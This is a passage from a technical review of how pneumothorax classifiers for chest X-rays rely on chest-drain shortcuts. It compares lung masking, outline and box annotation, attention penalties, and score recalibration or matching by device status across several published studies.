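Existing software can find the lungs automatically, so blacking out the rest of the image takes less work than outlining the disease. This removes the part of a drain outside the chest, along with text and wires near the border, but it can't remove the part that matters most, where the drain ends in the pleural space between the lung and the chest wall. A pneumothorax lies in the same space, so *Leveraging Anatomical Constraints with Uncertainty for Pneumothorax Segmentation* (2023) defines the relevant region as the lungs plus this space. A mask that follows the edge of a collapsed lung removes the pneumothorax, while a mask wide enough to keep the pneumothorax will usually keep much of the drain.

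Lung masks also miss parts of the lung, partly because the heart and other structures hide them. *Underestimation of lung regions on chest X-ray segmentation masks* (2024) compared standard masks with lung volumes from CT scans and found that the masks missed about 23% of the right lung and 33% of the left.

Masking removes some cues. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) trained networks on PadChest images with the lungs blacked out. Even when a box covered the whole lung area, AUROC for pneumonia was at least 0.74, compared with 0.60 for a simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and projection view. The area around the lungs therefore contains a lot of information about disease. Some of it is probably a shortcut, but some may be genuine, since fluid around the lung can extend beyond a lung mask. The experiment did not separate images with drains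 from those without.

### Supine radiographs from Munich

In *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021) tested whether training with outlines reduces reliance on drains. The team came from a Munich university hospital and the medical technology company Siemens Healthineers. Their test set had 3,062 radiographs of patients lying on their backs, 760 of them with pneumothorax. The main results concern the 677 cases with pneumothorax on one side only.

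The team compared two versions of a system in which one module locates the pneumothorax and another gives the disease score. For the hospital's own training images, medical students and radiologists marked the lung's edge and the chest wall, then joined them into a polygon. Radiologists checked every outline.

| | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 112,120 | 75,067 |
| Training images with pneumothorax | 4,992 | 3,993 |
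| Share of these with an outline | 47% | 100% |
| Training images from clinical sites outside the public datasets | none | 58% |
| Training images from the test hospital | none | 3.4% |

Overall AUROC for one-sided pneumothorax rose from 0.726 with Algorithm 1 to 0.877 with Algorithm 2. It rose from 0.601 to 0.831 for patients without a drain and from 0.767 to 0.892 for patients with one, so the gap between the two groups fell from 0.166 to 0.061.

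Rueckel and colleagues also varied which disease-free images (controls) they compared the pneumothorax cases with, giving a grid of nine comparisons. Arrows in the table run from Algorithm 1 to Algorithm 2.

| | Cases without drains (170) | All cases (677) | Cases with drains (507) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Controls with drains (293)** | Misaligned: Algorithm 1 no better than chance | – | Drains in both |
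| **All controls (2,302)** | 0.601 → 0.831 | 0.726 → 0.877 | 0.767 → 0.892 |
| **Controls without drains (2,009)** | Drains in neither | – | Aligned: at most 0.856 → 0.974 |

Across the grid, the share of cases with drains rises from left to right, and the share of controls with drains falls from top to bottom. A model that relies on drains should improve in both directions, and both algorithms generally did. Because treated pneumothoraces might simply be larger, the team repeated the grid for pneumothoraces less than 1 cm, 1 to 2 cm and more than 2 cm wide. In the misaligned comparison, Algorithm 1 failed at every size, while Algorithm 2 did significantly better for pneumothoraces over 1 cm.

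For pneumothoraces over 1 cm, whether patients had a drain no longer made a significant difference to Algorithm 2's performance. Its better performance on patients with drains remained clearest for the smallest pneumothoraces. Rueckel and colleagues suggest that training included too few of these because some were too small to outline.

#### How much of the improvement came from outlines

The fall in the AUROC gap from 0.166 to 0.061 overstates how much device dependence fell, because AUROCs move closer together as they approach 1. If scores are normally distributed with the same spread, the advantage for treated patients fell from about 0.67 standard deviations to 0.4, a drop of 41% rather than 63%. Algorithm 1 misranked 1.7 times as many pairs for untreated cases as for treated ones, and Algorithm 2 still misranked 1.6 times as many.

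Much of the gain probably came from better recognition of the disease. Only 13% of the controls had drains, so the 0.601 for untreated cases mostly reflects comparisons with drain-free controls. Even if the misaligned AUROC was 0.5, Algorithm 1 would have reached only about 0.62 on images without drains.

Rueckel and colleagues credit the outlines, but Algorithm 2 differed from Algorithm 1 in several other ways. It trained on images from new hospitals and dropped the pneumothorax images labeled only from the radiologist's report. Those are the images in which the lung may already have re-expanded. Cleaner labels and more varied patients could each have improved the results without outlines.

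Some of the new images came from the test hospital and included all four groups. They made up 3.4% of all training images, which the team considers too little to matter much, but the hospital could have supplied up to 19% of the positive images. It had set aside 766 pneumothorax images for training before the team removed those in which the pneumothorax was too small to outline. The team also describes dividing images rather than patients between training and testing. The 1,526 positive images came from 1,066 patients, so some patients may have appeared in both sets.

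Algorithm 1 is evidence against a simple benefit from outlines. It had outlines for 47% of its positive images, yet it could not tell patients with untreated pneumothoraces from disease-free patients with drains. CheXNet, a widely used network trained on ChestX-ray14 without outlines, failed in the same way. Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues (2022), in *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*, tested it on a larger set from the same hospital. In the misaligned comparison, its AUROC was 0.593 for the smallest pneumothoraces, 0.483 for the middle group and 0.550 for the largest. In the study by Rueckel and colleagues, algorithms trained on public data without outlines reached an overall AUROC of up to 0.778, higher than Algorithm 1's.

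Outlines may work only when nearly all the positive images have them, since training on the 53% without outlines still rewarded Algorithm 1 for using drains. Researchers could test this by training Algorithm 2 again on the same images and labels but without the outlines, a control that Rueckel and colleagues did not include.

### Boxes and outlines on SIIM-ACR

Saab, Hooper and colleagues come closer to that control in *Reducing Reliance on Spurious Features in Medical Image Classification with Spatial Specificity* (2022), because they trained all their networks on the same dataset. They compared image labels, boxes and outlines, which locate the disease with increasing precision.

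#### The theory

Their theory uses artificial images of 40 by 40 pixels, with an 8-by-8 square as the disease and a more conspicuous 12-by-12 square as the shortcut. An image label in effect marks every pixel of a diseased image as positive, though only 4% belong to the disease and 9% belong to the shortcut. An exact outline marks only the disease pixels as positive.

Saab and colleagues show that this changes two quantities. The first, the variance in brightness among the positive pixels, falls from about 9.5 to 1 in this example. They argue that the network will then represent diseased images more similarly, whether or not the shortcut is present. In their test on artificial images, misaligned AUROC rose as the labels became more precise.

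The second quantity is the mutual information between disease and shortcut among the positive pixels. It is zero for an exact outline, but it doesn't fall steadily as the labels get more precise. Putting the example's numbers into the team's formula gives 0.004 for an image label and 0.036 for an outline one pixel too wide on each side. This part of the theory therefore doesn't explain why a loose box would help.

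The theory also assumes that the shortcut never overlaps the disease, and in the artificial images the positions of the two squares are independent. Neither condition holds for drains, because doctors aim the tube at the trapped air and the tip often lies inside that air.

#### The result for drains

The SIIM-ACR experiment used 12,047 radiographs, 2,669 of them with pneumothorax, and kept 1,000 for testing. Saab and colleagues call their main measure robust AUROC, which is the same as misaligned AUROC.

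| Training | Overall AUROC | Misaligned AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Image labels, standard training | 0.909 | 0.455 |
| Image labels, Just Train Twice | 0.926 | 0.559 |
| Image labels, GEORGE | 0.920 | 0.634 |
| Boxes | 0.924 | 0.720 |
| Outlines | 0.933 | 0.820 |

Training with outlines raised misaligned AUROC by 0.365 without lowering overall AUROC. Removing a useful cue normally lowers AUROC on test images from the same archive, so the network must also have become better at recognising pneumothorax. Graf and colleagues' U-Net did equally well with and without drains in a small test, which is consistent with this result.

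The comparison is still flawed because the networks differed in more than their labels. The image-label networks were ordinary ResNet-50s, while the box and outline networks used a U-Net with a newer encoder, a learning rate 50 times as high and a different rule for choosing the final version. Saab and colleagues also describe altering the training images, for example by stretching them or changing the contrast, only for the box and outline networks. Some of the gain from 0.455 to 0.720 could come from these differences. The further gain from boxes to outlines is more trustworthy because the team trained both kinds of network in the same way.

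The misaligned AUROCs of the standard and box networks both have a published spread of 0.000 over three training runs, which is also odd because their overall AUROCs varied by 0.017 and 0.011. This may be a reporting error, so it is hard to judge how stable those two results are.

Even with outlines, misaligned AUROC was still 0.11 below overall AUROC. Saab and colleagues suggest that the network still used the drain to locate the air, but also that treated pneumothoraces may be more extreme and so easier to outline. If the second explanation is right, device dependence accounts for only part of the difference. It is also unclear whether outlines are the best option for this dataset, since Kina and Petersen report better results from recalibrating a standard network.

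#### When the shortcut lies inside the outline

Saab and colleagues repeated the experiment on photographs of skin lesions, with seven shortcuts such as hair, rulers and ink marks. Training with outlines raised the AUROC for melanoma from 0.359 to 0.727 on test images that reversed the correlations. Training with boxes gave 0.305. The boxes covered about 50% more of the image than the outlines and so included more of the shortcuts. Even with outlines, the network's performance depended most on shortcuts that often overlap the lesion, such as hair.

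A chest drain is only partly inside the pneumothorax, so outlines should work better for it than for hair. An ECG lead that crosses the trapped air could be a problem. An outline of a disease that fills much of the lung would contain most of the devices in the chest.

### Anatomy-guided attention

A newer approach leaves the network's output unchanged and penalises it for relying on the wrong part of the image. Hossain, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning To Focus*, call their version Locus. A pretrained segmentation model finds the relevant anatomy from a text prompt such as "lungs", so nobody has to draw anything. During training, a method called Grad-CAM estimates how much each part of the image contributes to the classifier's decision. The penalty is

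R = max(0, A_bg − A_fg),

where A_fg is the average contribution inside the lungs and A_bg is the average outside. The total loss is the classification loss plus 0.1 × R. If the averages are 0.2 inside and 0.3 outside, R is 0.1. If they are the other way round, R is zero, so the network can still use some of the background.

On ChestX-ray14 images, Locus raised a ResNet's accuracy from 80.6% with standard training to 88.3%. It again did better when Hossain and colleagues blurred the test images or added noise. But they did not test drains or any other device, and they left out the "No Finding" images, so the results do not cover false alarms in healthy patients.

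Locus probably would not stop the drain shortcut. Much of a drain lies over the lungs, so relying on that part raises A_fg and can lower the penalty. Replacing the lung mask with an outline of the pneumothorax would address this in principle, but Grad-CAM maps are coarse. For an image 224 pixels wide, a ResNet's last layer has 7 by 7 cells. Each cell would be about 5 cm wide on a chest film, enough to contain both a thin rim of air and the tube next to it.

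*The Importance of Background Information for Out of Distribution Generalization* (2022) found that penalising networks for using anything but the abnormal region did not improve on standard training for medical images. This is compatible with the segmentation results, because segmentation requires a network to predict where the disease is, while a penalty only discourages it from using other regions.

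### Annotation cost and unnamed shortcuts

Saab and colleagues use click counts to estimate the cost of drawing boxes and outlines. Once a clinician has found the pneumothorax, an image label takes one click, a box two and an outline about 45. At one second per click and $100 an hour, annotating 10,000 positive images would cost $280 more with boxes than with image labels, and $12,200 more with outlines than with image labels.

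Reading the images could cost more than outlining the disease. Rueckel and colleagues estimate that an experienced radiologist needs one to two minutes to read a supine film. If the archive's labels come from reports, someone has to look at each positive image again, which at the same hourly rate would cost about $17,000 to $33,000 for 10,000 images. This second reading would also improve the labels, because an image in which the radiologist can't find any air to outline may be mislabeled.

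Drain labels are easier to produce than boxes or outlines, and people without medical training have made them. But balancing requires drain labels for disease-free images too, which outnumber the positive ones about 20 to 1 in ChestX-ray14. Boxes or outlines therefore compare best with drain labels when the disease is rare.

A smaller training set may be enough to start with. Saab and colleagues reached a misaligned AUROC of about 0.65 with either boxes or outlines when they trained on only 600 images, half of them showing pneumothorax. With 2,200 images, outlines gave 0.749 and boxes 0.715, so the extra precision of outlines seems to help only in larger sets.

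With 600 outlined images, the team also trained the network to give pneumothorax pixels similar representations. This raised misaligned AUROC from 0.656 to 0.697, but the benefit had disappeared by 2,200 images. Hooper, Chen and colleagues argue in *A case for reframing automated medical image classification as segmentation* that segmentation networks have become much cheaper to train, so choosing image labels over outlines is less obvious than it used to be.

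The main advantage of outlines is that nobody has to know the shortcut in advance. Balancing the data by drain status may still let the network use ECG leads or other tubes, whereas an outline marks everything outside the disease as irrelevant. Rueckel and colleagues suggest that outlines could therefore protect against hidden shortcuts, but they tested only drains. The skin lesion results somewhat support this idea, since the outlines did not single out any of the seven shortcuts.

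For pneumothorax, bounding boxes are a sensible first annotation to pay for if a hospital has few positive images and no device labels. The hospital would still need drain labels on a test set to check whether the boxes had reduced the model's reliance on drains, and it should include the small untreated pneumothoraces that are hardest to outline.

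## Matching and recalibrating scores by device status

If a network adds about the same amount to the pneumothorax score of every patient with a chest drain, a hospital can subtract that amount afterwards, or training can penalise it. Neither correction requires removing information about the drain from the encoder or outlining the disease. Kina and Petersen developed both from an argument about calibration.

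### Why scores follow the disease rate

A model is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that 70% of the images it scores 0.7 show the disease. Standard training rewards calibration, because the usual loss is lowest when the score equals the true probability. If the network can recognise a drain, this also applies separately to images with and without one. Suppose the classification head has its own weight for the drain. When training has minimised the loss, changing that weight slightly makes no difference, which requires

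Σ (r − y) = 0 over all images with a drain.

The average score r among these images therefore equals the share labelled pneumothorax. In the 2,000-image example, this is 75% for images with a drain and, by the same reasoning, 25% for images without one.

Kina and Petersen conclude that standard training makes a classifier overconfident in one device group and underconfident in the other. The odds it learns are a product:

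odds of disease = odds in the device group × likelihood ratio of the lung signs.

The likelihood ratio is how much more common those signs are with pneumothorax than without it. The odds in the device group are 3 with a drain and 1/3 without one, so the odds for the same lungs are nine times as high when a drain is present.

A shortcut model can therefore pass the common fairness test of calibration within each group. The drain-only model assigns a score of 0.75 to images with a drain and 0.25 to those without. These scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups, but the model's misaligned AUROC is zero. Kina and Petersen suggest that calibrating both groups to the same disease rate may be a better aim.

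Researchers can check the argument for a particular network by plotting its scores against observed frequencies separately for each device group. Pedersen and colleagues plotted these curves for MedCLIP, but on PadChest they had only four pneumothorax images with a drain, far too few for a reliable curve.

### Moving both groups to the same rate

Recalibration replaces each group's own disease rate, π_d, with a common target rate, π*:

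new odds = old odds × [π* / (1 − π*)] × [(1 − π_d) / π_d].

If the target is 50%, the first bracket equals 1, so the formula divides the odds by 3 for patients with a drain and multiplies them by 3 for patients without one. The table applies this to eight invented patients.

| Patient | Original score | Recalibrated score |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax with drain | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Pneumothorax with drain | 0.70 | 0.44 |
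| Drain without pneumothorax | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Drain without pneumothorax | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Pneumothorax without drain | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Pneumothorax without drain | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Neither | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Before recalibration, both untreated patients score below both disease-free patients with a drain. Afterwards, the untreated patients score above them, so misaligned AUROC rises from 0 to 1. Aligned AUROC falls from 1 to 0.75 because the treated patient at 0.44 now ranks below a healthy patient at 0.46.

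Recalibration doesn't change the order of scores within each device group. One untreated patient with a pneumothorax scored 0.20, below a healthy patient without a drain at 0.22, and still ranks below that patient after recalibration. Recalibration corrects an offset between the groups, but not cases where the model failed to rank a pneumothorax above healthy lungs in the same group. In an emergency department where nobody has a drain yet, it shifts every score in the same direction and leaves the ranking unchanged.

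Recalibration can still change which patients are flagged. A recalibrated score reaches 0.5 when the original score reaches the group's disease rate, so a cut-off of 0.5 on the recalibrated scores is equivalent to original-score cut-offs of 0.75 for patients with a drain and 0.25 for those without. In the table, this catches one of the two untreated patients, whereas a cut-off of 0.5 on the original scores catches neither. However, it no longer catches one of the two treated patients.

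The choice of target rate has no effect on any AUROC, because the relative correction between images with and without a drain stays the same. With a target of 10%, the odds would be divided by 27 with a drain and by 3 without, which is still a ninefold difference. The target does matter when the scores are read as probabilities, since a score calibrated to a 50% disease rate is far too high for ordinary patients.

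Recalibrating the drain-only model gives every patient a score of 0.50, so its AUROC is 0.5 in every comparison. If a network's AUROC is higher than 0.5 after this correction, its original scores must have contained information besides the presence of a drain. A larger shift would be misleading, because raising the scores of all patients without drains above those of all patients with drains gives a misaligned AUROC of 1, even if the model uses no information about the lungs.

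### A penalty on average scores

Kina and Petersen's other method, score matching, corrects the offset during training. It penalises the spread of average scores between device groups, separately for patients with and without the disease. With variance as the measure of spread, the total loss is

L = L_disease + λ Σ_y Var_d(m_{y,d}),

where m_{y,d} is the average score for disease status y and device status d. The penalty is zero when treated and untreated patients with pneumothorax have the same average score, and disease-free patients with and without a drain do too.

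Take the earlier lung sign that appears in 75% of patients with pneumothorax and 25% of those without. Standard training gave scores of 0.90 with both the sign and a drain, 0.50 with only one, and 0.10 with neither, so the average scores are:

| | With drain | Without drain |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| No pneumothorax | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The variance in each row is 0.04, for a total of 0.08. A model that uses only the lung sign, scoring 0.75 or 0.25, has no penalty, but its disease loss is about 0.10 higher (0.56 compared with 0.46). Its total loss is therefore lower when λ exceeds about 1.2.

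Score matching constrains the network less than adversarial removal does, because it applies only to averages of the final score. The encoder can therefore keep drain information, and the method works with a frozen encoder. Estimating four averages from a batch is also easier than comparing whole distributions of features, although the averages for small misaligned groups will still be noisy.

However, the model can detect pneumothorax at different rates in treated and untreated patients even when their average scores match. If every treated pneumothorax scores 0.60, while half the untreated ones score 0.95 and half score 0.25, the averages are equal but the model misses half the untreated patients at a cut-off of 0.5. The penalty also has the same difficulty with re-expanded lungs as a within-class adversary, because it pushes the average scores of treated and untreated patients together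 even when their lungs look different.

An imperfect model can't satisfy this penalty and also be calibrated to both groups' original disease rates in the training data. Under the penalty, the average score is *m* for diseased patients and *n* for disease-free patients, with or without a drain. Calibration requires 0.75*m* + 0.25*n* = 0.75 with a drain and 0.25*m* + 0.75*n* = 0.25 without. The only solution is *m* = 1 and *n* = 0, which is perfect classification.

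Unlike recalibration, score matching doesn't need the device status of new patients.

### The comparison on CheXpert

Kina and Petersen compared their methods with standard training, a class-conditional adversary (CDAN), Just Train Twice, a class-conditional MMD penalty and deep feature reweighting. The main experiment used a DenseNet-121 on the CheXpert images described earlier. The benchmark has two versions of score matching, CSM and DCSM. The table gives averages over ten training runs.

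| Method, DenseNet-121 on CheXpert | Aligned AUROC | Misaligned AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.995 | 0.226 |
| Standard training, recalibrated | about 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Class-conditional adversary (CDAN) | 0.691 | 0.675 |
| Deep feature reweighting | 0.806 | 0.452 |
| Deep feature reweighting, recalibrated | 0.720 | 0.590 |
| Score matching (DCSM), recalibrated | 0.734 | 0.671 |

Recalibrating the standard network raised misaligned AUROC by 0.50, far more than sampling error could explain, but lowered aligned AUROC by about 0.27. This removed the gap between the two.

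This can raise or lower overall AUROC, depending on the test set. The AUROC within each device group doesn't change, so the weighted average from the section on measurement gives the effect directly. Overall AUROC would fall by about 0.12 on test images with the same proportions as the training images, and rise by about 0.06 on a set with equal numbers in all four groups.

Kina and Petersen report that both of their methods substantially outperform all the others. Their lead over deep feature reweighting is clear, but their lead over the adversary is only about 0.04 in aligned AUROC and 0.06 in misaligned AUROC. With 25 images in each group, a different sample of patients could put the adversary ahead. Recalibration has a firmer practical advantage because it doesn't require retraining the network. The adversary's results varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.07 for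 aligned AUROC and 0.06 for misaligned AUROC. Results for deep feature reweighting varied more (0.13 and 0.12).

The recalibrated network also had more information than the methods it was compared with, because it used each test patient's device status. Deep feature reweighting with recalibration had the same information but still did worse, with a misaligned AUROC of 0.590. Its new head seems to have become worse at ranking patients by the condition of their lungs, perhaps because it had many weights to fit to a small balanced set, whereas recalibration estimates only a few numbers.

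Kina and Petersen take the result as evidence that the shortcut damages the classification head and not the encoder. The case is in one way even stronger, because recalibration uses only the network's final score and the device status. The score must therefore already have contained useful information about the disease. But an AUROC of 0.73 is not high, and the encoder may have learned less about the lungs than it would have without the shortcut. Training the same network on an equally large set in which drains and pneumothorax were unrelated would show any difference.

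#### A rough test of the calibration argument

With this argument, we can predict the gap between aligned and misaligned AUROC if we assume that the log likelihood ratio is normally distributed with the same spread in every group, and that the network ranks patients within each device group with an AUROC of 0.73. If the network's scores also contain the full ninefold difference in odds, aligned AUROC should be 0.99 and misaligned AUROC 0.12. The measured values, 0.995 and 0.226, are reasonably close for such a small test set, so the behavior of a DenseNet trained on these images is largely consistent with Kina and Petersen's account.

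### SIIM-ACR and frozen encoders

The remaining experiments repeated the test on SIIM-ACR, and on CheXpert with two frozen encoders, Google's MedSigLIP and Microsoft's MedImageInsight. Both are foundation models pretrained on many kinds of medical images. For these encoders, Kina and Petersen tuned standard training once by ordinary validation loss and once by the harmonic mean of aligned and misaligned AUROC. Each pair of numbers in the table gives aligned AUROC, then misaligned AUROC.

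| Images and encoder | Method | Original | Recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIIM-ACR, DenseNet-121 | Standard training | 0.991, 0.496 | 0.893, 0.731 |
| | Score matching (CSM) | 0.926, 0.584 | 0.876, 0.661 |
| | Score matching (DCSM) | 0.873, 0.613 | 0.861, 0.630 |
| CheXpert, MedSigLIP | Standard, tuned by loss | 0.893, 0.568 | 0.757, 0.874 |
| | Standard, tuned by harmonic mean | 0.878, 0.577 | 0.692, 0.848 |
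| | Score matching (DCSM) | 0.681, 0.857 | 0.577, 0.912 |
| | Deep feature reweighting | 0.731, 0.630 | 0.767, 0.610 |
| CheXpert, MedImageInsight | Standard, tuned by loss | 0.898, 0.642 | 0.730, 0.893 |
| | Standard, tuned by harmonic mean | 0.899, 0.640 | 0.731, 0.895 |
| | Score matching (DCSM) | 0.773, 0.890 | 0.683, 0.943 |
| | Deep feature reweighting | 0.747, 0.689 | 0.758, 0.686 |

Tuning standard training by the harmonic mean made almost no difference to the original scores. Standard training has no correction to tune, so using device labels to choose its settings apparently helped little.

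On SIIM-ACR, recalibration worked better than either version of score matching, but the network still did better on aligned images than on misaligned ones. Its AUROC of 0.731 on misaligned images is lower than the 0.820 that Saab and colleagues reported for training with outlines on the same dataset. The two studies used different training and test images, so the difference doesn't show which method is better. No one has compared the two methods on the same images, or recalibrated a network trained with outlines.

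#### The reversed gap

With both frozen encoders, recalibration reversed the gap between aligned and misaligned images. MedImageInsight fell from 0.90 to 0.73 on aligned images and rose from 0.64 to 0.89 on misaligned images. Its harmonic mean improved from 0.75 to 0.80, which obscures the change from a 0.26 advantage for aligned images to a 0.16 disadvantage.

The most likely reason is overcorrection. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, the recalibration moved the two device groups' scores about 1.7 times as far as it should have for MedImageInsight and 1.4 times as far for MedSigLIP. On SIIM-ACR, it moved them only about three quarters as far as it should have. An exact correction for MedImageInsight would have given about 0.79 on both kinds of pair.

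The heads on the frozen encoders had also learned a much smaller offset than expected from the calibration argument. By the same rough test, a fully calibrated head on MedImageInsight should have had an aligned AUROC of about 0.98 and a misaligned AUROC of about 0.30. The measured values of 0.90 and 0.64 imply that it had learned only about a third of the expected offset. A simple head may not be able to detect drains reliably from features not trained for that purpose. Adjusting such a head for the full difference in disease rates would overcorrect it, which could be avoided by first checking its calibration within each device group.

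Overcorrection may not be the only cause, because score matching doesn't use the disease rates and it also reversed the gap with both encoders. Untreated pneumothoraces may be easier to see than treated ones in CheXpert, where a label taken from the report can apply to a lung that has already re-expanded. On SIIM-ACR, whose positive images all have a visible pneumothorax, the aligned AUROC stayed higher. That experiment used a different encoder, so an obvious next step would be to test MedImageInsight on SIIM-ACR. The average score in each of the four groups would also help to separate the two explanations.

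#### Correcting twice

Kina and Petersen note that recalibration helps standard networks but slightly worsens score-matched ones, and leave the reason to future work. From the table, the effect appears to depend on which group has the higher AUROC after score matching. With the frozen encoders, misaligned AUROC was already higher, and recalibration widened the gap. On SIIM-ACR, score matching had only partly closed the original gap, and recalibration improved the harmonic mean from 0.715 to 0.753 for CSM and from 0.719 to 0.727 for DCSM.

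Deep feature reweighting fits this pattern too. Recalibration barely changed its results on the frozen encoders, where its aligned and misaligned AUROCs were already fairly close. It had a larger effect on the DenseNet, where the two AUROCs were further apart. A team should therefore measure the remaining gap on validation images before adding a second correction.

### Knowing the device status of each patient

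Recalibration adjusts scores differently for patients with and without a drain, so an error in device status changes the score a lot. The untreated patient's score of 0.30 should rise to 0.56, but if a detector mistakes an ECG lead for a drain, it falls to 0.125. If the detector misses a drain in a disease-free patient who scored 0.40, the score rises to 0.67 when it should fall to 0.18.

Detecting a drain that isn't there is the more dangerous error, because it lowers the scores of untreated patients. A detector built to label training data may be especially prone to this error. For example, the very low cut-off in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* suits a search for treated patients but would be a poor choice for recalibration. A hospital could also take the device status from its own records, if they are up to date when the film is taken.

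A correct drain label may still not be enough, because a single correction for the whole group assumes that all drains affect the score equally. A network might raise the score a lot for a thick tube across the middle of the lung and very little for a thin one at the edge. The average correction would be too small for the thick tube and too large for the thin one. Kina and Petersen's CheXpert images probably understate this problem, since the team kept only images that their drain detector scored very high or very low.

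The correction also includes the effect of other cues that occur with drains. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the PadChest radiographs with drains also had an "R" marker in the corner, which can itself act as a shortcut. If a network relied on the marker, recalibrating by drain status would lower its scores for those images by about the right amount on average. But it would wrongly lower the score for a patient with a drain and no marker, and leave the score too high for a patient with only the marker. Score matching has a similar weakness because it compares averages for groups defined only by drain status.

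### Disease rates outside the benchmark

Kina and Petersen created the link between drains and pneumothorax by selecting images, and the resulting disease rates of 75% with a drain and 25% without are unlike those in a hospital. In the earlier set of 10,000 images with proportions close to CheXpert's, about 22% of patients with a drain and 6.5% of those without one have pneumothorax. The odds of pneumothorax are therefore about 4 times higher with a drain in this set, compared with 9 times in the selected images. Adjusting both groups to a pneumothorax rate of 10% would multiply the odds by 0.4 for patients with a drain and by 1.6 for those without.

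Even with the smaller factor, a fully calibrated network with an AUROC of 0.73 within each device group would have a misaligned AUROC of only about 0.30, compared with 0.12 in the benchmark. But there is less room for improvement, and applying the benchmark's factor of 9 in such a hospital would overcorrect. Each team has to estimate the rates from its own network's training data, accounting for any weighting or resampling that changed them.

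The prevalence formula also assumes that only the disease rates need correcting. If a new hospital uses different equipment, or its patients with drains have different lung signs, the likelihood ratios may be wrong. Adjusting the scores for a new disease rate can then worsen their calibration.

Doctors do not always want disease rates equalised between patients with and without devices. A drain makes pneumothorax more likely, so the best estimate of a patient's overall risk would take it into account. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting to Shifting Correlations with Unlabeled Data Calibration*, argue that cues whose link with the label changes between hospitals may still carry useful information. Their method, Generalized Prevalence Adjustment, uses unlabelled data to adjust a model's predictions to the correlations at a new site. They did not study devices, but a similar adjustment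 for drains could improve the overall risk estimate. It would also keep the device dependence that recalibration is meant to remove. A score meant to draw attention to an untreated pneumothorax should reflect what the lungs show, and the hospital can report the drain separately.
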